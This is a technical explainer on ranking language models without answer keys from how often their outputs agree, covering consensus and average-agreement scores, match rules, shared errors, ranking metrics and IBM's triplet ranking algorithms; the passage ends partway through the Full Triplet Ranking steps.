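# Ranking language models without answer keys from agreement on their outputs

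## The problem: ordering models when nobody has the answers

Researchers usually rank language models by giving them all the same questions and marking the outputs against an answer key, a set of answers accepted as correct. Ranking without an answer key means trying to recover the same order from the outputs alone, by looking at which models agree on which questions. Several methods do this, and on many question sets the order they produce is roughly right. But with all of them, a model that is right where all the others are wrong can look exactly like a model that is wrong on its own.

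A pool of n models answers N questions, each with K possible answers. K is four in ordinary multiple choice and practically unlimited when the task is to write a summary. The outputs fill a table with one row per question and one column per model. A normal benchmark has an extra column for the answer key. Here that column is missing, so the ranker has to order the models by accuracy without observing it. The ranker also starts with no prior knowledge of which models are good, a condition that *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues, 2024) states explicitly.

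### Why the key is missing, or wrong

One reason answer keys are missing is the cost of labelling. *ReasonerRank* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that labelling is slow and, in healthcare or law, requires domain experts. The cost also grows with the number of uses, since a firm that wants a model to triage its support tickets learns little from somebody else's test set. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) notes that a new or proprietary task may have no labelled data. A related public benchmark may exist, but if its questions have leaked into the training data, a high score can reflect memorized answers. In finance or breaking news, the facts can change faster than annotators can label them.

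Zhang and colleagues also list tasks such as creative writing, where experts would dispute any single answer. If no answer is correct, there is no accuracy to estimate, and a ranking based on agreement would only measure how conventional each model is.

Some questions are hard even for the people who write the answer key. FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. In a notice dated 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a human review would follow. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes the corrected version of 12 June, which addressed errors in 147 of the original 350 problems (42%). Epoch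 AI corrected 135 of these and removed 12, leaving 338 problems in the benchmark. Errors were no more common in the hardest tier (19 of 50 problems) than in the rest (128 of 300).

For a while, anyone who ranked models on FrontierMath was using a benchmark with faults in about two in five problems. The faults seem to have had little effect on the order. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts by the aggregator Backlist, reports that the correction raised scores and left rankings broadly similar. That is plausible if the faults lowered every model's score by about the same amount. The rankings would not have stayed similar if one model had been solving the faulty problems correctly while the others missed them, because the wrong keys would have marked its correct answers as wrong.

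Epoch AI describes checking models' written proofs as "extremely labor intensive". It suggests having models write them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each proof.

### Five questions, three models

An invented example with K = 4 defines the terms. The last column is only for the reader, because the ranker has no access to that information.

| Question | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Key (hidden) |
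|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | C | C | B | C |
| 3 | B | B | D | B |
| 4 | D | A | A | D |
| 5 | B | C | A | A |

The accuracy of model i, a_i, is the share of questions it answers correctly. Here the accuracies are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The agreement rate A_ij is the share of questions on which models i and j give the same answer, right or wrong, so it can be computed without an answer key. Models 1 and 2 agree on three of the five questions, so A_12 = 0.6. The other two rates are A_13 = 0.2 and A_23 = 0.4.

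The consensus answer to a question is the one the pool gives most often. It is A, C, B and A for the first four questions, and the fifth has none because all three models give different answers. The consensus is wrong on question 4, where models 2 and 3 make a shared error (they give the same wrong answer) and model 1 is uniquely right. On question 5 the weakest model is uniquely right, so being uniquely right does not by itself show that a model is strong.

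Because of that one shared error, model 2 agrees with the rest of the pool more often than model 1 does, although model 1 is more accurate. Without the error, A_23 would fall to 0.2, and the two models would agree with the rest of the pool equally often.

The guessing level is the accuracy a model gets by picking at random, which is 1/K, or 0.25 here. Two models that both guess will also agree on a quarter of the questions. When both are wrong, only K − 1 options remain, so they agree by chance 1/(K − 1) of the time, or one third. That is the baseline for judging whether models share errors more often than chance predicts.

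### Right answers coincide and wrong answers scatter

Every method of this kind treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. This requires some version of the assumption that a question has one correct answer and many incorrect ones. Models that are right must then agree, while models that are wrong will tend to give different answers.

The strict form of the assumption, which Dhurandhar and colleagues use for their first result, is that no two models ever give the same wrong answer. Two models then agree only where both are right, so their agreement rate A_ij cannot exceed the accuracy of the weaker model. Model i, with accuracy a_i, is wrong on a share 1 − a_i of the questions. Even if model j is right on all of those, its other correct answers are on questions that model i also gets right, so A_ij is at least a_i + a_j − 1. Two models with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 must agree on between 70%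 and 80% of questions, whereas accuracies of 0.9 and 0.4 allow only 30% to 40%. These ranges don't overlap, so the ranker can tell the two pairs apart without an answer key.

A looser form of the assumption lets any two models give the same wrong answer on up to a fraction m of questions, counted in the proof over all questions. Agreement can then exceed the weaker model's accuracy by up to m, so it may not reveal accuracy differences smaller than m. Dhurandhar and colleagues expect m to be small for long free-form outputs, because there are many ways to be wrong. The assumption fails for yes/no questions, which have only one possible wrong answer (K − 1 = 1), so two wrong answers always match. In the paper's simulations, every method tested did very poorly when there were few possible answers.

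Real models' wrong answers scatter only in part. Two wrong models differ quite often, but much less often than if they guessed at random. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models agree when both are wrong, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM (71 models, 14,042 questions), the average was 0.60, against a chance level of one third. On the Hugging Face leaderboard (349 models, 12,032 questions, most with ten options), it was 0.423, against a chance level of 0.127. Almost no pair of models fell below chance.

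The extremes are worse than the averages. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at a set of more than 12,000 ten-option questions and found 160 that all 37 models in its pool answered incorrectly. Random choice among the nine wrong options would put about 23% of the models on the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six more 36 of them did. (Some of those may be errors in the key. Nothing in the outputs would show the difference.)

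Agreement can still be useful when models share errors on this scale, because they can be right together far more often than they are wrong together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, models that miss a question pick the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, but the majority answer of 15 models is still correct on 84.3% of questions. The best single model reaches 90.5%, so marking the pool against the majority would penalise that model on a fair number of questions it had got right. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model is right, but the outputs alone do not identify which one.

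### Comparing answers is not marking them

Much of the work on ranking without an answer key has models grade one another. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) use judge models' choices between pairs of outputs to estimate both the quality of each model and the reliability of each judge. In Apartsin and Aperstein's system, a pool of models writes the questions, answers them and scores the answers, and the system gives less weight to a judge that disagrees with the rest of the panel.

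Agreement methods only need the answers that models have already given. The ranker checks which answers match, without prompting any model for an opinion on another's work. Dhurandhar and colleagues compare models in groups of three and call the third model a "judge", but judging can simply mean measuring which of the other two outputs is closer to the judge's own. For summaries, they measure closeness with ROUGE, a score that counts shared word sequences.

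The difference matters because a model that marks answers may recognise a correct one that it failed to find itself, much as a mathematician can follow a proof she would not have discovered. Comparing answers does not allow for this. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key, which is in effect the simplest comparison method. The resulting scores were too high for models less accurate than the reference model, because errors they shared with it counted as correct, and too low for more accurate models, because their right answers counted as wrong wherever the reference model had made an error.

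The problems with marking include a bias toward longer answers and toward outputs from the marker's own model family. Comparing short answers avoids the first bias but only partly avoids the second. Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company share more errors, which raises their agreement for reasons unrelated to correctness.

### Checking a recovered ranking

To test a method, researchers take questions that have an answer key, hide the key, and compare the method's ranking of the models with the ranking the key gives. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, ranked 16 models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where the models' true accuracies ranged from 39.59% to 81.62%. Because questions with a reliable key are ones people could answer, a method that works in any such test may do worse on the harder questions where it is actually needed.

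The two orders then have to be compared, and the choice of measure changes the verdict a good deal.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings of n models. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed ones score −1. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) uses tau in search evaluation to compare system rankings from human labels with those from machine-made labels, because tau measures the consistency of pairwise orderings. All pairs count equally, even when the two models hardly differ. In the MMLU ranking above, two versions of Mistral-7B score 58.97% and 58.94%, and swapping them lowers tau as much as swapping the top two models.

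Rank-biased overlap (RBO) measures how well two rankings agree, giving more weight to the top ranks. *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010) introduced it for lists such as search results. At each depth d, let O_d be the share of models that the two top-d lists have in common. RBO is a weighted average of these shares, with weight (1 − p)p^(d−1) at depth d. A smaller p concentrates the weight at the top. Dhurandhar and colleagues set p = 0.95, which gives the first depth a weight of 0.05, so their version is only mildly top-heavy. Zhang and colleagues weight all depths equally. With equal weights, a random order of n models scores (n + 1)/(2n) on average, a little over one half, so an RBO of 0.6 is poor.

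Mean average precision at k (MAP-k) measures how well the recovered top k matches the true top k. In the usual definition, each of the first k places in the recovered ranking that holds a true top-k model is scored by the share of places up to and including it that hold one. Average precision is the sum of these scores divided by k, and MAP-k is its mean over repeated trials. Set precision at k, which Zhang and colleagues report for k = 3, is cruder because it counts only the overlap between the two sets.

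None of these directly tests whether the top-ranked model is actually the best. Suppose ten models have the true order 1, 2, 3, …, 10, and a method returns 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, placing the best model fifth but keeping the others in order. Of the 45 pairs, four are reversed (model 1 against each of models 2 to 5), so tau is (41 − 4)/45 = 0.82. For RBO with equal weights, the overlaps are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 at the first four depths and 1 at the other six, so the average is 0.79.

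| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.82 |
| RBO, equal weights | 0.79 |
| MAP-5 | 1.00 |
| MAP-3 | 0.67 |
| Top model found | no |

MAP-5 is perfect, because the same five models fill the top five places in both lists.

A method can get a high RBO and still miss some of the best models. When Zhang and colleagues ranked 14 models on MMLU by how often each matched the majority answer, RBO averaged 0.80, but the method found only 61% of the true top three. On summaries, Dhurandhar and colleagues got an RBO of about 0.80 using their version of the most common answer, with a MAP-5 between 0.37 and 0.46. Such a method may be good enough for discarding the weaker half of a pool, but someone choosing a single model needs to know how often it ranks the best one first, which RBO does not measure.

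## Scoring by average agreement or by a consensus answer

The simplest rankings without an answer key use one of two scores. A model's average-agreement score is how often its answers match another model's, averaged over all the other models. Its consensus score is how often its answers match the consensus answer. Both scores require a rule for when two outputs count as the same answer. This rule is nearly trivial for multiple choice, but for longer outputs a bad rule can be enough to make the ranking unreliable.

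### Deciding whether two outputs match

Exact match treats two outputs as the same answer only if they are identical. This works for option letters once a program has extracted the letter from the surrounding text. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and converted letters and numbers to a standard form with a separate routine for each benchmark. Without such a step, "B" and "The answer is B" don't match, and two models can seem to agree more than others just because they format their answers the same way.

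Mathematical answers need a check for equivalence, because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as 1/2 and 0.5, or x² − 1 and (x − 1)(x + 1). A program can evaluate both numbers and compare them, or subtract one formula from the other and check whether the result simplifies to zero. If the rounding tolerance is too loose, the program can count different but close answers as matches.

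For summaries, Dhurandhar and colleagues used the version of ROUGE that is an F-measure on bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring words. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of the share of output X's bigrams that also occur in output Y and the share of Y's that also occur in X. It depends on phrasing, not meaning. "The drug raised blood pressure" and "the drug lowered blood pressure" share two of their four bigrams, so they score 0.5. "Patients' pressure went up on the medication" means nearly the same as the first sentence but scores 0 against it because they share no bigrams.

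Differences in length also lower the score. If all 10 bigrams of a short summary occur in a longer one with 40, the shares of matching bigrams are 1 and 1/4, and the F-measure is only 0.4. Models that write outputs of similar length therefore look more alike than they are.

Embedding similarity is meant to compare outputs by meaning. An encoder model turns each output into a vector, and the similarity of two outputs is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Answers to the same prompt share a topic, so nearly all of them score as similar. Tieman and Markou collected 190,000 responses to 100 open-ended prompts, and the average similarity for all 703 pairs of models lay between 0.61 and 0.84. These scores also barely helped identify which models make the same mistakes. On the ten benchmarks, chance-corrected agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and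 0.139 for the most distant pairs.

A measure based on file compression did better in the same experiment. Two texts with common patterns take less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. The pairs of models closest on this measure shared more errors than the most distant pairs (0.167 against 0.086), but only after Tieman and Markou subtracted the effect of which characters the texts contained. With the raw compression distance, the relationship was slightly reversed.

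An entailment model estimates whether one text implies another, so it can distinguish "raised" from "lowered". But one text can imply another without the reverse being true. A vague summary such as "the article describes a drug trial" follows from every specific one, so a one-way test would count a vague model as agreeing with all the others. Testing both directions prevents this but doubles the computation, which is already heavy. The summary data that Dhurandhar and colleagues used had 40 models and 3,000 prompts, which gives 780 pairs of models and 2.34 million comparisons in each direction. They gave up on entailment for summaries because it took too much computation, and used it only on a pool of four chatbots.

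Another option is to have a language model decide whether two answers match. This matcher must then be checked against human judgements, and percentage agreement is a poor measure for that. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that if 70% of responses are correct, a matcher that always returns "correct" agrees with the human 70% of the time. A matcher that can grade only 60% of responses and guesses on the rest reaches 80%. The paper instead uses Scott's π, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

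Random mistakes in matching do less harm than systematic ones. Suppose the comparison comes out wrong with probability p, whichever models are involved. A true agreement rate A then shows up as

A(1 − p) + (1 − A)p = p + (1 − 2p)A.

With p = 0.2, every gap between models shrinks to 60% of its original size. The expected order stays the same, but sampling noise can more easily hide the smaller gaps. In simulations with ten models and only 50 questions, Dhurandhar and colleagues found that ranking by the most common answer got worse quickly as p rose. A shared writing style is worse than noise because it raises agreement between particular pairs of models on every question, so adding questions doesn't average it out.

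### Refusals and blank answers

Some outputs contain no usable answer because the model refused, ran out of space, or wrote something the program cannot parse. One option is to drop the item only from the comparisons it affects. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) did this when it compared two judge models' labels for 572,688 outputs, 43 of which had no usable label. A stricter option is to drop the item for every model. *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (2026) computed agreement among five models only on the 44 scenarios that all five had rated.

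How the ranker handles missing labels hardly matters when 43 are missing out of half a million, but it matters a lot when a model refuses selectively. If a model declines the questions that are hardest for it, dropping only its blanks leaves it with the easy questions, on which the models agree, and its score rises. Dropping those questions for every model treats the models equally but discards many of the questions that distinguish them. A single model that refuses often could then leave the ranker with very little data.

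A third approach is to give blanks a separate code. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz, 2026) recorded refusals and parsing failures as "response_error" in a test with 11 models. If a code like that is compared like an ordinary answer, two refusals count as agreement, and several refusals can become the consensus. It seems safer to let a blank match nothing, including another blank. This is closest to ordinary marking, where a blank earns no credit.

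### Computing the two scores

For the average-agreement score, the ranker computes the agreement rate A_ij for every pair of models and then averages each model's rates with the n − 1 others:

S_i = (1/(n − 1)) × the sum of A_ij over all j ≠ i.

The model with the highest S_i ranks first. In the five-question example above, the scores are 0.4 for model 1, 0.5 for model 2 and 0.3 for model 3, so the shared error puts model 2 first.

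The consensus score C_i is the share of questions on which model i gives the consensus answer, meaning the answer with the most votes. With more than two options, that answer can have less than half the votes (*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, 2026).

The two scores can give different credit for the same answer. If 60% of the other models give the same answer as model i, average agreement gives model i 0.6 for that question. Consensus scoring gives it 1 if that answer is the most common and 0 if it isn't. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, used both methods to pick the best of six models for each intermediate step of its pipeline, where it had no correct answers. It compared each model with the mean prediction of the other five on steps where it considered hard voting unreliable, and used a majority vote on yes/no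 steps.

Average agreement is also more practical for free text because it doesn't require a consensus text. Dhurandhar and colleagues had to construct one for their summaries, using the 256 most frequent bigrams in the pool's outputs. Such a list favours longer summaries. Under the F-measure, a summary whose bigrams are all on the list scores 0.38 if it has 60 different bigrams and 0.64 if it has 120.

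A ranker can also pick one model at random for each question, use its answer as the reference, and average the results over many repetitions. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (Jung and Lease, 2012) did this with 1,000 draws. For accuracy, the result converges to S_i, because the chance that model i matches a randomly drawn other model is the share of other models that gave the same answer. If the draw can also pick model i itself, the expected score is (1 + (n − 1)S_i)/n, which ranks the models in the same order.

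Consensus scoring also needs a rule for ties. De-Marcos and colleagues gave each tie to the alphabetically first label. Only 0.44% of their items were tied, rising to 1.44% in the most difficult condition, so the rule can't have distorted their results much. But in a task with the labels "background", "method" and "result", every tie involving "background" went to "background", which slightly favours any model that overuses that label.

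A random draw among the tied answers removes this bias. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) uses the expected value of the draw instead, so an answer in a two-way tie earns half a point. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* tried both a fixed tie-breaking rule and a random one, and its main statistic changed by at most 0.009. Its votes came from repeated runs of one model, so the result may not apply to a small pool of different models, such as a pool of two, where every disagreement is a tie.

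### Leaving the scored model out of the consensus

A plain consensus score counts a model's own answer as one of the votes, so it partly compares the model with itself, which average agreement never does. In the five-question example, if all three models vote on every question and the three-way tie on question 5 is split evenly, the consensus scores are 0.67, 0.87 and 0.47. Each model gets a third of a point for question 5, even though it agrees with no other model on that question.

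If the ranker instead forms a separate consensus for each model from the other two models' answers, the scores drop to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the same as the average-agreement scores. The two methods always give the same scores with three models if the ranker splits ties evenly. Model 2's undeserved lead over model 1 falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

A model's own vote matters most where the others are closely split, because a single vote can then settle the consensus. The effect shrinks as the pool grows. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) scored four models, each in two modes, against their joint consensus, and for this reason calls the resulting correspondence with accuracy "a slight upper bound". De-Marcos and colleagues also kept the scored model in the consensus, and they argue that this avoids circularity because the consensus comes from all the models.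 That seems backwards, since the model under test casts one of the 11 votes, which introduces a small amount of circularity.

*ConfTriage* (2026) applies the same leave-one-out design to human experts. It compares each radiologist's rating of a lung nodule with the median rating of the other readers, and drops the nodule if that median falls on the ambiguous middle value. *CoCoReviewBench* also describes its scoring as leave-one-out, but on yes/no steps it includes the held-out model's vote in the reference, which is the option that at least four of the six models chose, with half a point for a three-three split.

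Leaving a model out of the consensus used to score it doesn't remove the votes of its near copies. On the HELM leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that a Llama 3.2 vision model and the Llama 3.1 text model gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both missed. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, the rate was 99.87%, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. If one model in such a pair is scored against a consensus that includes the other, its own answers are in effect still being counted. A careful ranker would leave out the whole family and also look for undeclared copies, which agreement rates reveal without an answer key.

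Holding a model or its family out of the consensus still leaves some circularity, and it does nothing about errors that unrelated models share. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025), which scores 18 models against the grade most of them gave, acknowledges the risk of circularity.

### When average agreement gives the right order

Average agreement provably ranks models correctly under three assumptions. First, the models' errors are independent, so knowing that one model is wrong doesn't help predict whether the others are. Second, a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong options. Third, the questions are equally hard, so model i has the same chance a_i of answering each one correctly.

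Two models agree if both are right, or if both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option. Under the assumptions, the expected agreement rate is

A_ij = a_i a_j + (1 − a_i)(1 − a_j)/(K − 1).

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses this expression as a baseline. Two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of questions, and only agreement above the baseline indicates that the models are similar for some reason other than their accuracy. Computing the baseline requires the models' accuracies, so a ranker without an answer key cannot make this correction directly.

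To compare models i and j, look at how often each of them agrees with some third model k:

A_ik − A_jk = (a_i − a_j) × [a_k − (1 − a_k)/(K − 1)].

The bracket simplifies to (K a_k − 1)/(K − 1), which is the competence D_k of model k. Competence is accuracy on a scale where guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 1, and it is negative for a model that does worse than guessing. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) applies the same linear correction to agreement rates. Each of the two scores S_i and S_j also contains the rate A_ij, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is

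S_i − S_j = (a_i − a_j)/(n − 1) × the sum of D_k over all the other models k.

The more accurate of two models gets the higher score whenever the competences of the remaining models add up to more than zero. A single strong model among the rest can make up for several that do a little worse than guessing.

The ranker cannot read this condition off the agreement rates, however. Substituting competence for accuracy in the formula for A_ij gives

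A_ij = 1/K + ((K − 1)/K) D_i D_j,

and the product D_i D_j is the same if both competences change sign. With four options, models that are right 47.5% of the time have a competence of 0.3, and models that are right 2.5% of the time have a competence of −0.3. A pool of either kind has an agreement rate of 0.3175 for every pair. That the pool beats guessing is something the ranker has to assume.

Here is the calculation for five models with K = 4. The last two columns give the accuracy of the other four models' consensus, with ties broken at random, and each model's score against that consensus.

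| Model | Accuracy a_i | Competence D_i | Average agreement S_i | Accuracy of the others' consensus | Consensus score C_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.867 | 0.597 | 0.835 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.733 | 0.562 | 0.865 | 0.701 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.600 | 0.520 | 0.891 | 0.634 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.467 | 0.472 | 0.910 | 0.558 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.924 | 0.475 |

Both scores rank the models correctly, but average agreement compresses a 40-point range of accuracy into 18 points, most strongly at the top. Models 1 and 2 are 0.035 apart in average agreement and models 4 and 5 are 0.055 apart, although both pairs differ by 0.1 in accuracy. The gap between two models depends on the summed competence of the other three. That sum is 1.4 for the top pair, which is compared with the three weakest models, and 2.2 for the bottom pair, which is compared with the three strongest.

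The consensus score is less compressed, with a range of 28 points, because a vote among four models is more accurate than most of its voters. It slightly handicaps the best model, model 1, because the consensus of the other four is right 83.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for the consensus that scores model 5. In this pool, the handicap narrows the gaps between models but doesn't change their order. Ties are also fairly common in such a small pool. The four models that score model 1 tie on about 13% of questions.

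Compression would be harmless with unlimited questions, since only the order of the scores matters. With a finite number, it makes close models harder to separate, although the noise also shrinks, which partly offsets the smaller gap. Separating models 1 and 2 by two standard errors takes about 100 questions with an answer key and about 180 with average agreement.

Real wrong answers don't spread evenly, and the derivation can account for some of this. Let h be the chance that two wrong models give the same wrong answer. If h is the same for every pair, D_k in the result becomes a_k − h(1 − a_k), which is positive only when a_k exceeds h/(1 + h). With four options and evenly spread errors, h is 1/3 and the threshold is 0.25, the guessing level. On HELM, where the average h was 0.60, the threshold rises to 0.375, so a model has to do noticeably better than guessing before agreement with it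 counts in another model's favour. The near copies above show that h also differs a good deal between pairs. When it does, two similar models can gain on a better one whatever their accuracy.

### Questions where the rest of the pool does worse than guessing

The assumption that all questions are equally hard fails badly in practice. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026) tested six models on about 2,500 four-option questions about Bazi, a traditional Chinese system of fortune-telling. All six were right on 44.9% of the questions and all six were wrong on 8.2%. Six equally accurate, independent models would each need an accuracy of about 87.5% to be right together that often. On equally hard questions, such models would then all be wrong about four times in a million. (The paper selected its questions partly by looking at model results, which may have changed the mix of easy and hard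 ones.)

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found the same kind of clustering in a much larger pool. On three sets of language-inference questions, all 32 models disagreed with the human label on 38, 8 and 4 items. If the models' errors were independent, the expected number of such items would be far below one per set. According to the paper, unequal difficulty can produce this pattern without any more specific source of shared error.

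Unequal difficulty does more than add noise. Let a_i(q) be model i's chance of being right on question q, and D_k(q) the competence of model k on that question. If the models' errors are independent once the question is fixed, the earlier result holds for each question separately:

S_i − S_j = the average over q of [a_i(q) − a_j(q)]/(n − 1) × the sum of D_k(q) over the other models.

A better chance of answering a question correctly raises a model's expected score if the other models do better than guessing on that question, and lowers it if they do worse. Questions that every model is sure to get right contribute nothing to the difference between models' scores, because all the models agree on them.

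So it isn't enough for the other models to beat guessing on average. Suppose again that there are five models and four options, and that each model is right with probability 0.8 on 80% of the questions. On the remaining 20%, which are hard, model X is right 70% of the time and each of the other four 5% of the time. X's overall accuracy is 0.78 and each of the others' is 0.65, which is far above guessing. But on the hard questions, the others each have a competence of −0.27. X's average-agreement score is therefore 0.026 below that of the other models, so the most accurate model ranks last.

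So far, wrong answers have been spread evenly over three options. The effect is stronger if each hard question has one tempting wrong answer and every model that misses the question picks it. Models then choose between only two answers on each hard question, and the other models' competence on it falls to −0.9. X now finishes 0.088 behind. To draw level, it would have to get practically all of the ordinary questions right, while the others get 80% right. With evenly spread errors, an advantage of about 6 points on those questions would have been enough.

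How often models agree on a wrong answer depends on the benchmark. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured how often panels of four models from different families were right when all four gave the same answer. These unanimous answers were always correct on the competition problems of AIME-2024, and 99.5% were correct on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Only 76.9% were correct on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more answer options. On the remaining 23% of unanimous GPQA questions and 30% of unanimous MMLU-Pro questions, all four models gave the same wrong answer, so a fifth model that answered correctly would have matched none of them.

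## Ranking models three at a time

When a ranker averages agreement over the whole pool, a weak model's answers count as much as a strong model's. In 2024, Dhurandhar and colleagues at IBM proposed comparing models in groups of three and looking for the worst in each group. They took the idea from everyday life, where an expert can tell a knowledgeable person from a novice, and the knowledgeable person can tell that the expert knows more than the novice. If all three judge each other, the novice gets two votes against, even if nobody knew at the start who the expert was. Two people would not be enough, because each could only judge the other.

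The triplet rule applies this to models. For each of three models, it checks which of the other two is closer to that model, and it ranks the model that loses both of its comparisons as the worst. Two algorithms in the paper, the quick Greedy Triplet Ranking and the thorough Full Triplet Ranking, repeat this rule until the whole pool is ranked.

### The closest pair outvotes the third model

The judge in the computation only compares answers, whereas the expert in the analogy understands why the novice is wrong. IBM's *Using on your data*, the usage notes for the published code, gives an example for multiple-choice answers. For a judge c and two contestants a and b, the code counts the questions on which each contestant matches c, leaving out those on which a and b agree. The contestant with more matches wins, and a tie goes to a. Leaving out the shared answers doesn't affect who wins, because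 each such question would add the same amount to both counts, so the judge prefers the contestant it agrees with more often.

Agreement is symmetric, so A_12 = A_21. Suppose A_12 is the largest of the three rates in a triplet. Model 1's vote then goes to model 2 over model 3, because A_12 > A_13, and model 2's vote goes to model 1 over model 3, because A_12 > A_23. These two votes form a majority against model 3, whose own vote can't change the result. The triplet rule is therefore equivalent to finding the two models that agree most and dropping the third.

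In the five-question example from the start, the rates are A_12 = 0.6, A_13 = 0.2 and A_23 = 0.4. The rule keeps models 1 and 2 and correctly drops model 3, the least accurate. It does not rank models 1 and 2 against each other.

The dropped model also has the lowest average agreement in its triplet, because its two agreement rates are the two smallest of the three, while each of the other models has the largest rate and one of the smaller ones. For a pool of three models, the triplet rule therefore picks the same worst model as average agreement. Any advantage over average agreement must come from how an algorithm combines many triplets.

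This argument assumes a symmetric comparison, but the comparison may not be symmetric when a language model reads two outputs and picks the better one. For summaries, the F-measure is symmetric, so the argument still works if the judge averages similarity over the prompts. It can fail if the judge instead counts the prompts on which each of the other two models comes closer to its own output. Model 1 may then rank model 2 above model 3, model 2 may rank model 3 above model 1, and model 3 may rank model 1 above model 2, each on two thirds of the prompts. Each model is then ranked lower once, so there is no worst model.

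### Greedy Triplet Ranking

The greedy algorithm makes repeated passes through the pool and ranks two models in each pass.

1. Take the first three models and drop the worst.
2. Add the next model to the two survivors and again drop the worst of the three. If there is a tie, drop the newcomer. Continue until every model has had its turn.
3. Give the two survivors the next two places in the ranking. In the first pass, pick one of them at random as the best model. In later passes, let the model in first place judge which of the two is closer to itself, and put that one ahead.
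4. Start a new pass with all the dropped models, as long as there are at least three.
5. If one model is left at the end, put it last. If two are left, let the model in first place decide their order.

The five-model pool from the discussion of average agreement can serve as a test. The accuracies run from 0.9 for model 1 down to 0.5 for model 5, each question has four options, and the errors are independent. The expected agreement rates are as follows.

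| | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.727 | 0.640 | 0.553 | 0.467 |
| Model 2 | | 0.580 | 0.507 | 0.433 |
| Model 3 | | | 0.460 | 0.400 |
| Model 4 | | | | 0.367 |

Suppose the models enter in the order 4, 2, 5, 1, 3.

| Pass | Triplet | Closest pair | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2, 5 | 2 and 4 (0.507) | 5 |
| 1 | 2, 4, 1 | 1 and 2 (0.727) | 4 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 and 2 (0.727) | 3 |
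| 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 3 and 4 (0.460) | 5 |

Models 1 and 2 remain after the first pass, and a coin toss decides which of them ranks first. That model is then used to compare models 3 and 4. Model 1 agrees more with model 3 than with model 4 (0.640 against 0.553), and so does model 2 (0.580 against 0.507), so model 3 takes third place either way. Model 5 comes last. The ranking is correct apart from the order of models 1 and 2, which is left to chance.

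Near copies can ruin this ranking. If model 4 also has an accuracy of 0.5 and always gives the same answers as model 5, then with the same order of entry, the first triplet contains both copies and the algorithm drops model 2. It then drops models 1 and 3 as they arrive, because no new model can agree with either copy as much as the copies agree with each other. The copies, which are the two worst models, take the first two places, and one of them becomes the judge for the rest of the ranking. Average agreement is less vulnerable, because the copy contributes only one of the n − 1 rates in a model's score. In a pool this small, that one rate still raises both copies to 0.575, level with model 1 and ahead of models 2 and 3.

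### Full Triplet Ranking

The full algorithm has every model judge every pair of the others. It also gives each model a reputation, which determines how much its votes count.

1. For every pair of models i and j and every judge k, set y_ijk = 1 if k prefers i to j, and 0 otherwise.
2. Set every reputation r_k to 1.
3. For every pair, add up the weighted votes for i over j: m_ij = (1/n) × the sum of r_k y_ijk over all judges k.
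4. Set z_ij = 1 if m_ij ≥ m_ji, and 0 otherwise. Model i has then won or tied its contest with model j.
5. Compute new reputations as the share of contests each model won or tied: r′_i = (1/(n − 1)) × the sum of z_ij over all j.
6. Add up the absolute changes from r to r′. If the total is at most a small constant ε, stop and rank the models by reputation. Otherwise replace r with r′ and go back to step 3.

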